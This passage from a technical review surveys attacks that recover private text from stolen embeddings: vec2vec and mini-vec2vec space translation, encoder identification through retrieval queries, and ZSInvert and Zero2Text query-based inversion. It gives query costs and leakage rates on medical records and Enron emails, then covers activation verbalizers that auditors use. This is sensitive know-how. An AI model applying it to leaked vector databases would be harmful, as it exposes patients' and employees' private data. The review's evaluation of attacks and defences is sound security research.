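They trained each translator on a million embeddings per encoder, computed from separate sets of 64-token passages in Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. The stolen set can be much smaller. With a million GTR embeddings and only 50,000 GTE embeddings, top-1 accuracy was still 81%, but it was 1% with 10,000 GTE embeddings. Training usually took one to seven days on a GPU.

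### How closely the translations match

An encoder's backbone is the pretrained language model that its developers started from. GTE, E5 and Stella all have a BERT backbone, GTR is built on T5, and IBM's Granite on RoBERTa. Jha and colleagues tested all 20 translations between these five encoders on new passages from Natural Questions:

| | Same backbone (6 translations) | Different backbones (14 translations) |
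|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, raw vectors | 0.38 to 0.68 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
| Top-1 accuracy, raw vectors | 99% to 100% | 0% |
| Cosine similarity, vec2vec | 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| Top-1 accuracy, vec2vec | 99% to 100% | 82% to 100% |

The highest similarity, 0.92, is for Stella to GTE, but the raw vectors of those two encoders already matched perfectly. The evidence that vec2vec works comes from pairs of encoders with different backbones, whose raw vectors match no better than chance.

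Top-1 accuracy is a better measure here than cosine similarity, which is misleading. Jha and colleagues also tried optimal transport, a family of methods that match two sets of points as a whole, and made the task easier by giving it embeddings of the same texts from both encoders. From Granite to GTE, its output had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct vectors, almost as high as vec2vec's 0.87, but its top-1 accuracy was 0%, compared with 95% for vec2vec. GTE's embeddings probably all point in broadly the same direction, so even a rough average of them is close to any one of them.

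Results were uneven across a few other encoders. With a large Qwen encoder, vec2vec matched 92% of GTE embeddings to the right Qwen vector among 1,024 candidates, even though Qwen's embeddings have 2,560 dimensions and GTE's have 768. That translator took 20 days to train. With CLIP, which embeds both pictures and text, top-1 accuracy ranged from 72% for translation from CLIP to Granite to zero for translation between CLIP and GTE in either direction.

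Training is also unreliable. Jha and colleagues trained one translator between related encoders and another between unrelated encoders, running each 15 times with different random starting values and a fixed training budget. Top-1 accuracy reached 80% in 14 runs for the related pair and 3 for the unrelated pair. For their main results, they kept the best of several runs. An attacker can't measure top-1 accuracy without known pairs, so they would have to choose a run by another measure, such as its training losses.

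### What the translated vectors reveal

Jha and colleagues then applied the same translators to tweets, medical records and company emails, none of which resembles Wikipedia much. Matching remained fairly accurate for tweets, with top-1 accuracy between 53% and 100% for encoders with different backbones, although there were only 800 candidates. It was much worse for records from MIMIC, the hospital collection, with 8,192 candidates:

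| Translation | Cosine, Wikipedia | Top-1, Wikipedia | Cosine, medical | Top-1, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0.74 | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 0.87 | 95% | 0.85 | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.82 | 1% |
| E5 to GTE | 0.90 | 100% | 0.87 | 60% |
| Stella to GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% |

Medical records are much more alike than Wikipedia passages on random subjects, so a translated embedding can be close to the correct record's embedding and still be closer to those of hundreds of other records. Its cosine similarity to the correct embedding barely changes when this happens.

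An attacker may be able to infer a patient's diseases without finding the exact record. To test this, Jha and colleagues embedded 2,673 disease descriptions with the attacker's encoder and took the ten closest to each translated record. They counted a success if at least one of the ten was correct. For encoders with different backbones, this worked for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% for untranslated vectors and 76% to 100% for an attacker with the right encoder. For encoders with the same backbone, translation lowered the success rate in all six cases. From GTE to E5, for example, it fell from 63% to 37%. An attacker who suspects that the unknown encoder is related to their own should therefore try the untranslated vectors first.

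To recover text, they translated the embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron and applied the method of Zhang and colleagues, which searches for a text whose embedding matches a given vector. After translation, the search only has to query the attacker's own encoder. They then used GPT-4o to label whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. It labeled up to 80% of the emails as leaking information, depending on the pair of encoders, and up to 67% of tweets in a similar test.

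The judge's question is easy to satisfy, since a reconstruction that reveals only the general subject of an email leaks some information. These percentages therefore don't measure how many emails came back in readable form. An email with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" became a sentence about emails discussing an employee complaint at "NROn". A notice that an expense report was ready for approval became one about an upcoming expense statement, with a garbled date.

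The cosine similarities of vec2vec's translations, which range from 0.74 to 0.87 between unrelated encoders, help explain why exact wording is so hard to recover. In Wang and colleagues' test, noise that lowered embeddings' similarity to the originals to just 0.92 was enough to ruin a trained inverter's output. Translation errors are not random noise, so the two cases may differ, but an inverter trained on clean vectors would probably do badly on translated ones too.

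### mini-vec2vec

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the adversarial training with a few standard steps and the neural network with a single matrix. The method first subtracts the average vector from each set of embeddings and rescales the results to length 1. It then uses k-means, a common clustering algorithm, to divide each set into 20 clusters, and calculates the similarities $S_{ij}$ between the cluster centres within each space. The best matching between the two sets of clusters is the reordering $\pi$ that maximises

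$$\sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

In the example with medicine, law and sport, the correct matching scores $0.5^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30$, counting each pair of clusters once. Matching the three subjects to clusters 1, 2 and 3 in that order scores 0.17. Twenty clusters have more than $10^{18}$ possible matchings, so a program searches for a high-scoring one from 30 starting points.

The matched centres can then serve as anchors, so each embedding gets a relative representation of 20 numbers. Because some matches will be wrong, Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and joins the results into one list of 600 numbers per embedding, in which the correct matches outweigh the errors.

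These lists make embeddings from the two spaces comparable. For each embedding in the first set, the method finds the 50 most similar in the second and averages their original vectors. It uses an average because no embedding in the second set comes from the same text. This gives thousands of approximate pairs, enough to fit an orthogonal matrix $W$ with the formula that Maystre and colleagues used.

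The first matrix is rough, so Dar refines it. The method maps a sample of 10,000 embeddings with $W$, finds their 50 nearest neighbours directly in the second space, fits a new matrix to these better pairs and averages it with the old one:

$$W \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}W + \tfrac{1}{2}W_{\text{new}}$$

After up to 100 rounds, a last step corrects the matrix using the centres of 500 clusters. Dar tested the method on the same five encoders, again with Natural Questions, and compared the results with the published figures for vec2vec:

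| | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings per encoder | 1,000,000 | about 26,000 |
| Time per translation | 1 to 7 days on a GPU | under 10 minutes on a CPU |
| Top-1 accuracy, different backbones | 82% to 100% | 96% to 100% |
| Average rank of the correct vector, different backbones | 1.02 to 2.88 | 1.01 to 1.10 |

The results were also stable, with almost identical accuracy across three runs for each translation. The main exception was the GTR and GTE pair, where the method often settled on a worse solution until Dar raised the number of clusters from 20 to 30. Even the worse solutions had a top-1 accuracy of about 90%.

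Mini-vec2vec's cosine similarities, between 0.49 and 0.71, can't be compared directly with vec2vec's higher ones, because Dar had removed the average vector. That vector makes up roughly 30% to 70% of an embedding's length and makes unrelated texts look similar.

A nearly orthogonal matrix works surprisingly well here, given how poorly the orthogonal map did in Chen, Cao and colleagues' test with 30 known pairs. The encoders and the task differed, but the number of pairs probably matters too. Thirty exact pairs leave most of a 768-dimensional rotation undetermined, unlike thousands of approximate ones.

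The simpler method uses an orthogonal matrix, so it works only between vectors with the same number of dimensions, whereas vec2vec's adapters accept any number. All five encoders meet this requirement because they produce 768-dimensional vectors. Dar tested only whether vectors matched, on a single collection, and did not try to recover text.

### When the two collections differ

Neither method has been tested on the most realistic version of the attack. Jha and colleagues' translators were trained on a million Wikipedia-based embeddings from the unknown encoder before they translated any medical records. A thief with a hospital's database would have only medical embeddings from that encoder, and would have to match them to embeddings of whatever texts they could collect.

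Both methods could go wrong in that case. Vec2vec's discriminators push translated vectors to resemble those of a typical sample of the attacker's texts, so if those texts are general, the vectors of some medical records would have to be translated into vectors for texts about sport or geography. Mini-vec2vec matches every cluster in one set to a cluster in the other, whether or not they share a subject. Dar explicitly assumes that both sets of texts come from the same underlying distribution. An attacker who knows that the database belongs to a hospital could use public medical texts, but it is unknown how closely they would have to resemble the records.

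### When more than one match fits

Some clouds of points can be matched in more than one way, even when the collections are alike. If the clusters for medicine, law and sport all had a similarity of 0.3 to one another, all six ways of labelling them would fit equally well. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for two models that agree on all distances. The correct map is the only one that fits if and only if the data has no symmetry, meaning that the points can't be rearranged while preserving both the distances and how densely the points lie.

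They also showed that exact symmetry is rare, since a small irregularity is enough to break it. Common losses for training encoders counteract this somewhat by pushing embeddings to spread evenly over a sphere, the most symmetrical arrangement possible. The results with Natural Questions suggest that text embeddings keep enough irregularity anyway.

Near-symmetry can be a problem too. Syrota and colleagues matched pairs of image models trained on photographs of faces, which look much the same when flipped left to right. Their method succeeded in 28 of 35 attempts. In each of the other seven, the closest match for at least 87% of faces was the mirror image. This fit looks almost as good as the correct one, so someone without known pairs would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

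Other failures are easier to detect. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) rotated one cloud until its dense regions overlapped those of the other. They started from many random rotations and kept the result with the best overlap. A high overlap score usually meant a good alignment. They also used the method to join the first part of one image classifier to the last part of another. On handwritten digits, the combined classifier was 96.6% accurate, compared with 96.8% when they fitted the rotation to known pairs. For CLIP and for word vectors in different languages, the method often needed some known pairs.

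These methods also fail if the distances between the same items differ too much between the two models. Syrota and colleagues trained image models on pictures of clothing with different assumptions about how the vectors should be distributed. Even the best rotation fitted to the true pairs matched only 7% of images between these models. Their own method matched 87% without pairs, but it measures distances with each model's decoder, which someone with only stolen vectors doesn't have. Text encoders avoid much of this problem because developers train them with similar goals. Language models' hidden states aren't trained this way, which is one reason to screen the models for compatibility before combining them.

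Matching is easier if both models have embedded the same texts, even in an unknown order. Syrota and colleagues proved that the correct match is then recoverable even from symmetrical data, because the distances within a random sample are almost certainly all different. The proof assumes that these distances are exactly the same in both models. In real text encoders they are only roughly the same, which may be why optimal transport failed in Jha and colleagues' tests even though both models had embedded the same texts.

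### Identifying the encoder instead

An attacker who can identify the encoder that produced the vectors may not need to match spaces at all. The Embedding Inference Attack, a retrieval test that Raelijohn and colleagues published in July 2026, is meant to identify the encoder. It needs no vectors or known pairs, but it requires queries to a search system, and it recovers the encoder's name but no text.

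For each query, the attacker compares the documents $S_v$ that the search system returns with the documents $S_c$ that a candidate encoder selects from a copy of the same collection:

$$J = \frac{|S_v \cap S_c|}{|S_v \cup S_c|}$$

If two sets of three documents have two in common, $J$ is 2/4, or 0.5. Any value below 1 rules the candidate out. With three documents per query, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions were each enough to rule out every wrong candidate. With five documents, 4,547 were. Each of the 11 strings of random letters was also enough in both cases.

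Raelijohn and colleagues also attacked a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. The chatbot generally refused to respond to random letters, but the system still returned the documents it had found, and the attack needed only those. The best defence they tested was to withhold documents with a low similarity to the query. A threshold of 0.5 stopped all the random strings, although 580 of the ordinary questions still worked when the system returned three documents. The threshold did not affect search quality for the large encoder E5-large-v2, but for another encoder, LaBSE, it cut the share of relevant documents found from 54% to 15%.

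An inverter trained on the identified encoder should recover far more text than one applied to translated vectors. But a private encoder won't be among the candidates, so an attacker who has no text-embedding pairs and can't query the encoder still has to match the two spaces.

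## Searching for the text with queries to the target encoder

An attacker who can query the target encoder doesn't need to translate its vectors. They can guess a text, have the encoder embed the guess, and check how close the result is to the stolen embedding $e$. If $\phi$ is the target encoder, inversion becomes a search for the text with the highest similarity:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

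Vec2text's corrector makes the same comparison, but it has to be trained on millions of embeddings from the target encoder. Two newer methods, ZSInvert and Zero2Text, need no training on the target, so an attacker can use them on a new encoder immediately.

### How ZSInvert searches

In ZSInvert, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, an ordinary language model proposes guesses and the target encoder scores them. The method uses beam search, which writes a text from left to right while keeping several partial texts, in this case 30, instead of one. At each step, the language model lists 30 likely next tokens for each partial text. The encoder embeds all 900 extended texts, and the search keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the stolen embedding.

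The first draft is usually rough because the open-ended prompt gives the language model no information about the subject, and because the search starts by comparing the embedding of two or three words with that of a whole text. ZSInvert therefore repeats the search with a prompt to paraphrase the best draft so far. If that draft mentions a hospital, medical words become likely proposals from the first token onwards.

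A correction model then rewrites the result. This is a language model trained to turn the output of such searches into the original texts, and it is the part of ZSInvert that transfers between encoders. Zhang and colleagues trained it on inversions of 400 documents embedded with Contriever, an open encoder for search. They then used it unchanged on three other encoders, including GTE-Qwen, which is built on the language model Qwen. These are the F1 scores, from 0 to 100:

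| Target encoder | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| GTR | 31.81 | 54.39 |
| GTE | 38.10 | 52.93 |
| GTE-Qwen | 22.95 | 50.41 |

Like the inverters that read a language model's answers, the correction model works only with text, so it can transfer between encoders. Transfer only requires the search to make similar mistakes on different encoders, and the gains of 15 to 27 points suggest that it does. But if the 400 documents resemble the test texts, some of the gain in F1 may come simply from the model making its output sound more like those documents.

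### Why similarity fell when the text improved

Correction raised F1 but lowered the cosine similarity between the reconstruction's embedding and the stolen one. This can happen because the search selects texts only for their similarity. It picks the best of 900 candidates at every step, so it tends to find odd combinations of words that bring the embedding closer to the stolen one, and one wrong word can offset the effect of another. The correction model learned to restore the original wording, and when it replaces some of these words, the errors that remain no longer offset each other.

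The original text would have a similarity of 1, so a perfect correction would raise both scores. An imperfect correction can contain more of the right words and still have a lower similarity. An attacker who kept only the text with the highest similarity might therefore discard the better reconstruction.

The search that Wang and colleagues ran on noisy embeddings was also ZSInvert, and its output had the same weakness, a high similarity but little of the original wording. The search does have an advantage over vec2text here. For embeddings of 768 numbers and noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.01$ per number, the difference between the target and draft embeddings contains noise of length

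$$\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{d} \approx 0.39$$

The corrector in vec2text takes this whole difference as input, while a search uses only one number, the similarity. If the clean embeddings have length 1, the noise in a draft's embedding changes the similarity by about 0.01. That is small enough for a search to tell a text on the right subject from one on the wrong subject, but probably too large for it to choose between two near-synonyms. Wang and colleagues instead trained a denoiser and an inverter on noisy embeddings from the target. Their BLEU score was about two and a half times that of vec2text trained on the same kind of noisy data, and they also did much better than ZSInvert.

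ZSInvert also produced the leakage rates of up to 80% that Jha and colleagues reported for Enron emails, with GPT-4o as a lenient judge. They ran it on translated embeddings, so searching with the original embeddings should reveal at least as much.

### What a search costs

Zhang and colleagues describe ZSInvert as query-efficient. That is true for a few texts, but not for a database. With 30 partial texts, 30 proposals for each, 32 tokens and nine rounds, the number of candidates is

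$$30 \times 30 \times 32 \times 9 = 259{,}200$$

If the first draft takes a separate round, the total is 288,000. The real number could be lower if the program stops early or stores the embeddings of repeated candidates, but each stolen text needs its own search.

Vec2text needs 5 million queries to train on a new encoder, and far fewer for each text after that. By this count, ZSInvert needs fewer total queries for up to 17 to 19 texts. But the 5 million queries cover only one embedding per training passage. Vec2text's corrector also trains on the embeddings of first drafts, which would roughly double the training queries and raise the limit to about 40 texts.

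Providers of commercial encoders usually charge by the token, which favours ZSInvert a little more because most of its candidates are unfinished. Its candidates average about 16 tokens, so a search sends a little over 4 million tokens. At the price Morris and colleagues gave, 35 dollars for 5 million documents of 70 tokens, inverting one text would cost about 43 cents. Inverting about 80 texts would cost as much as encoding vec2text's training passages.

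Neither sum is large. An attacker with a few valuable embeddings saves more on training time, since Elaasar and Lopes needed about 300 GPU-hours to train vec2text for text-embedding-3-small. Queries to a public encoder require only computing time.

### Zero2Text

Kim and colleagues reduced the number of queries by having a local encoder score most of the candidates. Their method, Zero2Text, also generates text from left to right with a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and keeps ten partial texts. The local encoder is all-mpnet-base-v2, an open model. Its vectors aren't comparable with the target's, so the attack fits a linear map between the two spaces and refits it after every token.

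For each partial text, the language model proposes up to 1,000 next tokens. Zero2Text leaves out tokens that are too similar to one another, so the proposals cover a wide range of meanings. The local encoder embeds every extended text, and the current map $W$ estimates where the target encoder would place it. Only the most promising candidates go to the real encoder. Each query produces a new known pair, and the attack uses all the pairs collected so far to calculate a new map:

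$$W = (E^\top E + \lambda I)^{-1}E^\top \tilde{E}$$

$E$ contains the local embeddings of the queried texts, and $\tilde{E}$ contains the target's embeddings of the same texts, with one row per text. This is ridge regression, the same regularised least squares that Chen and colleagues tried with ALGEN, but it maps from the attacker's space to the target's. The penalty $\lambda$, set to 0.1, guarantees that the inverse exists even when there are fewer pairs than dimensions.

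The new map then rescores all the candidates, including those that were never sent to the target. The score of candidate $i$ combines the language model's preference $y_i$ with the estimated similarity to the stolen embedding:

$$S_i = Z(y_i) + c\, Z(\cos(e_i W, e))$$

$Z$ puts the two quantities on the same scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The weight $c$ measures how well the map is working, as the average cosine similarity between the mapped and real embeddings of the texts just queried. When the map is poor, the language model's estimate of a sentence's plausibility counts for more.

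Zero2Text makes 150 queries for the first token. For the second, it makes 40 for each of the ten partial texts, then 32 each for the third, and so on down by a fifth each time. Rounded down, with at least one query per partial text, this comes to 203 queries for each over the remaining 31 tokens:

$$150 + 10 \times 203 = 2{,}180$$

Kim and colleagues report exactly this average. The search uses more than half of its queries on the first four tokens, when the map has little data. The texts are short at that stage, so a search sends only 13,880 tokens in total, or about six per query.

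The table compares the number of queries for different numbers of stolen texts. The vec2text counts include the 5 million training queries but not the embeddings of first drafts. Elaasar and Lopes used the five-correction version, with about six queries per text, and Kim and colleagues ran the 50-round version.

| Method | Queries per text | 10 texts | 1,000 texts | 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
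| vec2text, five corrections | about 6 | 5.0 million | 5.0 million | 5.1 million |
| vec2text, 50 rounds and eight drafts | 3,144 | 5.0 million | 8.1 million | 36 million |
| ZSInvert | 259,200 | 2.6 million | 259 million | 2.6 billion |
| Zero2Text | 2,180 | 21,800 | 2.2 million | 21.8 million |

Zero2Text needs fewer queries than the five-correction version of vec2text for up to about 2,300 texts. It needs fewer than the 50-round version for any number of texts, because that version makes more queries per text even after training.

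### How much Zero2Text recovers

Kim and colleagues tested Zero2Text on the same 200 web passages and 200 biomedical texts as in their rerun of ALGEN. They also replaced the local encoder with a larger one, mE5-Large-Instruct. These are the ROUGE-L scores, from 0 to 100:

| Target encoder | MS MARCO, mpnet | MS MARCO, mE5 | PubMed, mpnet | PubMed, mE5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 18.73 | 23.61 | 16.81 | 20.44 |
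| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 22.55 | 25.22 | 19.92 | 20.55 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 25.55 | 29.30 | 25.64 | 26.26 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 26.08 | 29.16 | 24.61 | 24.79 |

ALGEN scored between 13.7 and 15.7 on the same texts. The difference in phrasing, measured by BLEU-2, is larger. On MS MARCO, Zero2Text scored 11 to 17 with the mpnet encoder, while ALGEN stayed below 3. For the passage about BACnet, a building-automation protocol, Zero2Text recovered both the name and the purpose, while ALGEN described a storage unit.

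Zero2Text probably does better than ALGEN because its known pairs lie closer to the stolen embedding. ALGEN fits one map to texts that may have nothing to do with the stolen one. Zero2Text fits a new map for each stolen embedding, using texts that the search has already brought closer to it. When Kim and colleagues passed the original PubMed texts through Zero2Text's finished maps, the results had cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.54 to the correct embeddings for the two OpenAI encoders, about twice ALGEN's. This fits Chen, Cao and colleagues' finding that two encoders agree on distances only between texts that are close together, which makes a map easier to fit when it only has to work for texts near the stolen one.

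The comparison also favors Zero2Text, because it made 2,180 queries for every text, or 436,000 per collection of 200 texts, while ALGEN had 1,000 known pairs for the whole collection. Kim and colleagues call Zero2Text training-free and correctly stress that it uses no leaked pairs, but it collects more than twice as many pairs for a single text as ALGEN had for all 200. Someone with leaked pairs but no access to the encoder can use ALGEN but not Zero2Text. Raelijohn and colleagues list query access as a requirement for both Zero2Text and ZSInvert.

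A fully trained vec2text also performs much better than the version in this test. With text-embedding-3-small as the target, Elaasar and Lopes reached a BLEU of 63.3 on health-related instructions, while Kim and colleagues' best BLEU-2 for the same encoder was 20.9. BLEU-2 is the easier measure because it only requires matching words and word pairs. The test texts were different, and Kim and colleagues' were probably longer, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

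Kim and colleagues left ZSInvert, the most similar method, out of their comparison. On GTR, Zero2Text scored 26.4 on ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words, and ZSInvert had an F1 of 31.8 before correction and 54.4 after it. The texts and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of ZSInvert's lead seems to come from its correction model, which Zero2Text lacks. An attacker could probably add one without any more queries, since a correction model only reads text.

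Adding noise to the embeddings reduces how much text Zero2Text recovers, but only strong noise reduces it by much. With one of the two privacy mechanisms, ROUGE-L on PubMed embeddings from text-embedding-3-small fell from 25.6 to 22.9 at a medium setting and to 13.8 at the strongest. Overwhelming random noise gave 9.7, so the strongest setting removed about three quarters of what the attack recovered beyond chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that such defences are insufficient. They didn't measure how well search still works with the noisy embeddings, so it's unclear from their results whether a company could use that much noise in practice.

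### Pooled and noisy token vectors

Both methods search for a match to one embedding of a whole text. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, tested a ZSInvert-style search on a different kind of target. In their system, a user's device sends a language model on a server a series of vectors instead of a written prompt. An encoder on the device computes a hidden state $h_i$ for each token and averages them in blocks of $k$, a step called pooling:

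$$u_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=(j-1)k+1}^{jk} h_i$$

With $k = 4$, a prompt of 72 tokens becomes 18 vectors. The device adds random noise to each vector, rescales it to length 1 and sends it to the server. The server's model was trained to answer from these vectors without the text.

The search used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write candidates and ran for up to ten rounds on medical prompts. In one test, Yoon and colleagues compared the candidate's vectors with the target's block by block. ROUGE-L stayed low, and more rounds didn't consistently raise it. In the other, they averaged all the noisy vectors into one, the kind of embedding ZSInvert was designed for. The best score was below 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 1.

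Yoon and colleagues attribute the failure to pooling and noise together, and conclude that encoders with pooling offer stronger protection. But they didn't run the search on pooled vectors without noise, so pooling might have contributed little to the failure. They also describe only the search and its repeated rounds, not the correction model that added so much to ZSInvert's scores. The encoder may also have contributed to the failure. With an ordinary text encoder, rising cosine similarity indicates that the search is getting closer to the original text. Yoon and colleagues trained their encoder to help another model answer questions, so cosine similarity may be a poor guide to whether a candidate is right.

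An inverter trained on the noisy vectors did much better. Yoon and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, a small language model, on pairs of texts and noisy vectors from another set of medical prompts. It reached a ROUGE-L of 0.44 with blocks of four tokens, 0.34 with blocks of eight and 0.18 with blocks of sixteen. Much of the overlap is stock phrasing, because every prompt gives a patient's age, sex, medical history and symptoms in the same form. In one reconstruction, a 46-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis became a 6-year-old woman with high blood pressure.

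The server's results are better evidence that the vectors still contain details. Yoon and colleagues tested the system on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are short phrases from an accompanying passage. The server received the passage and question only as pooled, noisy vectors, but its 8-billion-parameter model gave the right phrase 71% of the time, compared with 89% without noise. The model may have known some answers already, but the same base model got fewer than 2% right when the device instead replaced words in the text at random. A model trained to read the vectors can therefore still recover specific words from them, even though the search failed.

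## Reading one model's hidden states with another model's decoder

An auditor with a model's weights can collect as many of its hidden states as they like, but they need a verbalizer to describe what those states contain. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a kind of verbalizer that takes an especially large amount of compute to train and run. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start the verbalizer and the reconstructor as copies of the target model and train both with reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a trained NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every hidden state it describes.

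Two frameworks from 2026 let several target models share one decoder, which spreads the training effort across them. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* gives each target an adapter that converts its hidden states into input for the shared decoder. *One Adapter Pair per Model* translates hidden states into the space of a model that already has an NLA. Both require texts paired with the target's hidden states for them, so they suit auditors better than people who have stolen hidden states.

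### Turning a hidden state into soft tokens

The shared decoder in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* is an ordinary language model, usually Qwen3-4B. The adapter gives it 64 soft tokens, vectors that replace word vectors in its input but don't have to match any real word. For Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter turns one hidden state of 4,096 numbers into 64 vectors of 2,560 numbers each.

A linear layer first converts the hidden state into eight context vectors. The adapter also contains 64 query vectors, one for each soft token, which it learns in training and then uses for every hidden state. Each query collects a weighted mixture of the context vectors, a step known as cross-attention. In simplified form:

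$$Z = Q + \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(QW_q)(CW_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) C W_v$$

$Q$ contains the queries, $C$ contains the context vectors, the $W$ matrices are trained weights, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors being compared. The softmax turns each query's eight comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. The adapter does this twice, with a small network after each round. It has about 241 million parameters.

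Training has two stages. In the first, the decoder's weights stay fixed while the adapter learns to make the decoder write out the text up to the hidden state's position. The loss is cross-entropy, as is usual for inverters. The 469,000 training texts include Wikipedia entries, news, scientific abstracts, tweets and requests to chatbots, none longer than 64 tokens.

In the second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about the text without seeing it. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote about 950,000 question–answer pairs. Its instructions for Wikipedia texts were to write "this person" instead of a name, use no more than 15 words and avoid copying four words in a row, so that the questions would reveal little. For a passage about an online streamer, one question is about the type of video games the person streams. The adapter continues training on these pairs together with a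 LoRA correction to the decoder's weights.

For a new target, an auditor can repeat both stages or use adapter-only transfer, which trains only a new adapter and leaves the decoder and its LoRA as they were after training on another target. The decoder's ability to follow questions then comes entirely from its training on the earlier model.

### How much a foreign decoder loses

The researchers tested the method on 1,500 questions of three kinds: classification questions about things like tone or intent, questions about specific facts, and requests for the gist of a text. These are the ROUGE-L scores, from 0 to 1, for hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B:

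| Decoder | Classification | Facts | Gist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.264 | 0.286 |
| Qwen3-4B, both stages on Llama | 0.289 | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-4B, new adapter only | 0.277 | 0.240 | 0.266 | 0.257 |

Changing the decoder barely changed the classification and gist scores. Nearly all of the loss was in the fact score, which fell by 10% with full training and 19% with adapter-only transfer.

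Some of that loss probably comes from Qwen3-4B being half the size of Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers kept the same Llama hidden states and tried larger and smaller Qwen3 decoders, the overall scores were:

| Decoder | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

The Qwen decoder of about the same size as Llama scored only 0.003 lower on ROUGE-L than Llama's own decoder, and the 14B decoder scored higher than Llama's. An auditor can therefore make up for a mismatch between models by using a larger decoder. The researchers describe the 8B decoder as worse than the 4B one on every measure of the generated text, but in their own results it scored better on all of them except BERTScore.

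A small decoder takes less compute to train, though. For a 12B target, one pass through the training data for both stages took 14.3 GPU-hours with the 4B decoder and 33.6 with the target as its own decoder. The auditor can save the target's hidden states beforehand, so the target doesn't need to be in GPU memory during training.

The same Qwen3-4B decoder also worked with two Gemma models and with Yi-1.5-34B, scoring between 0.266 and 0.299. With Qwen3-4B as the target, adapter-only transfer from Llama scored slightly higher than native training, 0.260 against 0.254. But the native version may have used a smaller LoRA, so this is not good evidence that transfer helps.

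All of these scores are low, mostly for reasons other than transfer. LatentQA, an existing method in which a model learns to describe its own hidden states, scored 0.285 on Llama. Patchscopes, which requires no training, scored 0.071. Two language models also graded 50 answers of each kind from Qwen3-4B's native verbalizer. Of the answers about facts, 64% to 70% scored at least 3 out of 5 for topic, but only 24% to 30% did for details. Of the answers about gist, 8% to 16% scored at least 3 for topic and 4% to 6% did for details.

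In one example, the original text reports that Syria withdrew security forces from several places in Lebanon. The verbalizer wrote that Lebanese forces were moving into a refugee camp to stop Palestinian refugees. This answer would score above zero on ROUGE-L because it shares several words with the original, but the country, the action and the reason are all wrong. Some correct answers may also come more from the decoder's training than from the hidden state, and control experiments can help distinguish the two sources.

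A shared decoder is also difficult to extend once several adapters depend on it. When the researchers trained a verbalizer on classification and gist and then added fact questions, its BERTScore on facts rose from 0.143 to 0.366, but its score on the original tasks fell from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on all the tasks together avoided most of this trade-off. It's safer to decide which questions the decoder should answer before connecting other models to it.

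### Building a shared space

*One Adapter Pair per Model* introduces the Universal Activation Bus, which connects models through a common vector space. An auditor can then translate a hidden state from any connected model into the space of any other, including one with an NLA.

Fitting such a space requires hidden states that correspond to the same text, which is difficult when two tokenizers split words differently. One might split "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", and another into "unbeliev" and "able". The two models then have no hidden states for the same text until the end of the word. The researchers therefore use matched prefixes, which are openings of a text that end at a token boundary in every tokenizer, and take the hidden state of the last token. Such endpoints are easy to find, since for each model they checked, at least 99.8% of the endpoints shared by the other models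 were also token boundaries in its own tokenizer.

Hidden states also vary much more in some directions than in others. A least-squares fit would concentrate on the directions with the most variation and neglect the rest, so the method first rescales each model's hidden states:

$$N_m(h) = W_m\left(\frac{h - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}\right)$$

This subtracts the average $\mu_m$ and divides each number by its standard deviation $\sigma_m$. The matrix $W_m$ then removes the correlations between the numbers, a step called whitening. Suppose two of the numbers have a correlation of 0.9. After the division, the variance is 1.9 in the direction where they rise together and 0.1 in the direction where they differ. Whitening multiplies the first direction by about 0.7 and the second by about 3, which brings both variances close to 1. Information in the second direction then counts almost as much in training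 as information in the first.

Each model $m$ has one matrix $A_m^{\text{enc}}$ that leads into the shared space and another, $A_m^{\text{dec}}$, that leads out of it. All models also share two small networks, $\Phi^{\text{in}}$ and $\Phi^{\text{out}}$:

$$E_m(h) = \Phi^{\text{in}}\big(A_m^{\text{enc}} N_m(h)\big), \qquad D_m(z) = N_m^{-1}\big(A_m^{\text{dec}}\,\Phi^{\text{out}}(z)\big)$$

A vector $z$ in the shared space has 3,072 numbers. Translating a hidden state from model $m$ to model $n$ takes one step in and one step out:

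$$\tilde h_{n \leftarrow m} = D_n\big(E_m(h_m)\big)$$

Ten models need ten pairs of matrices, whereas a separate map for each direction between every two models would take 90.

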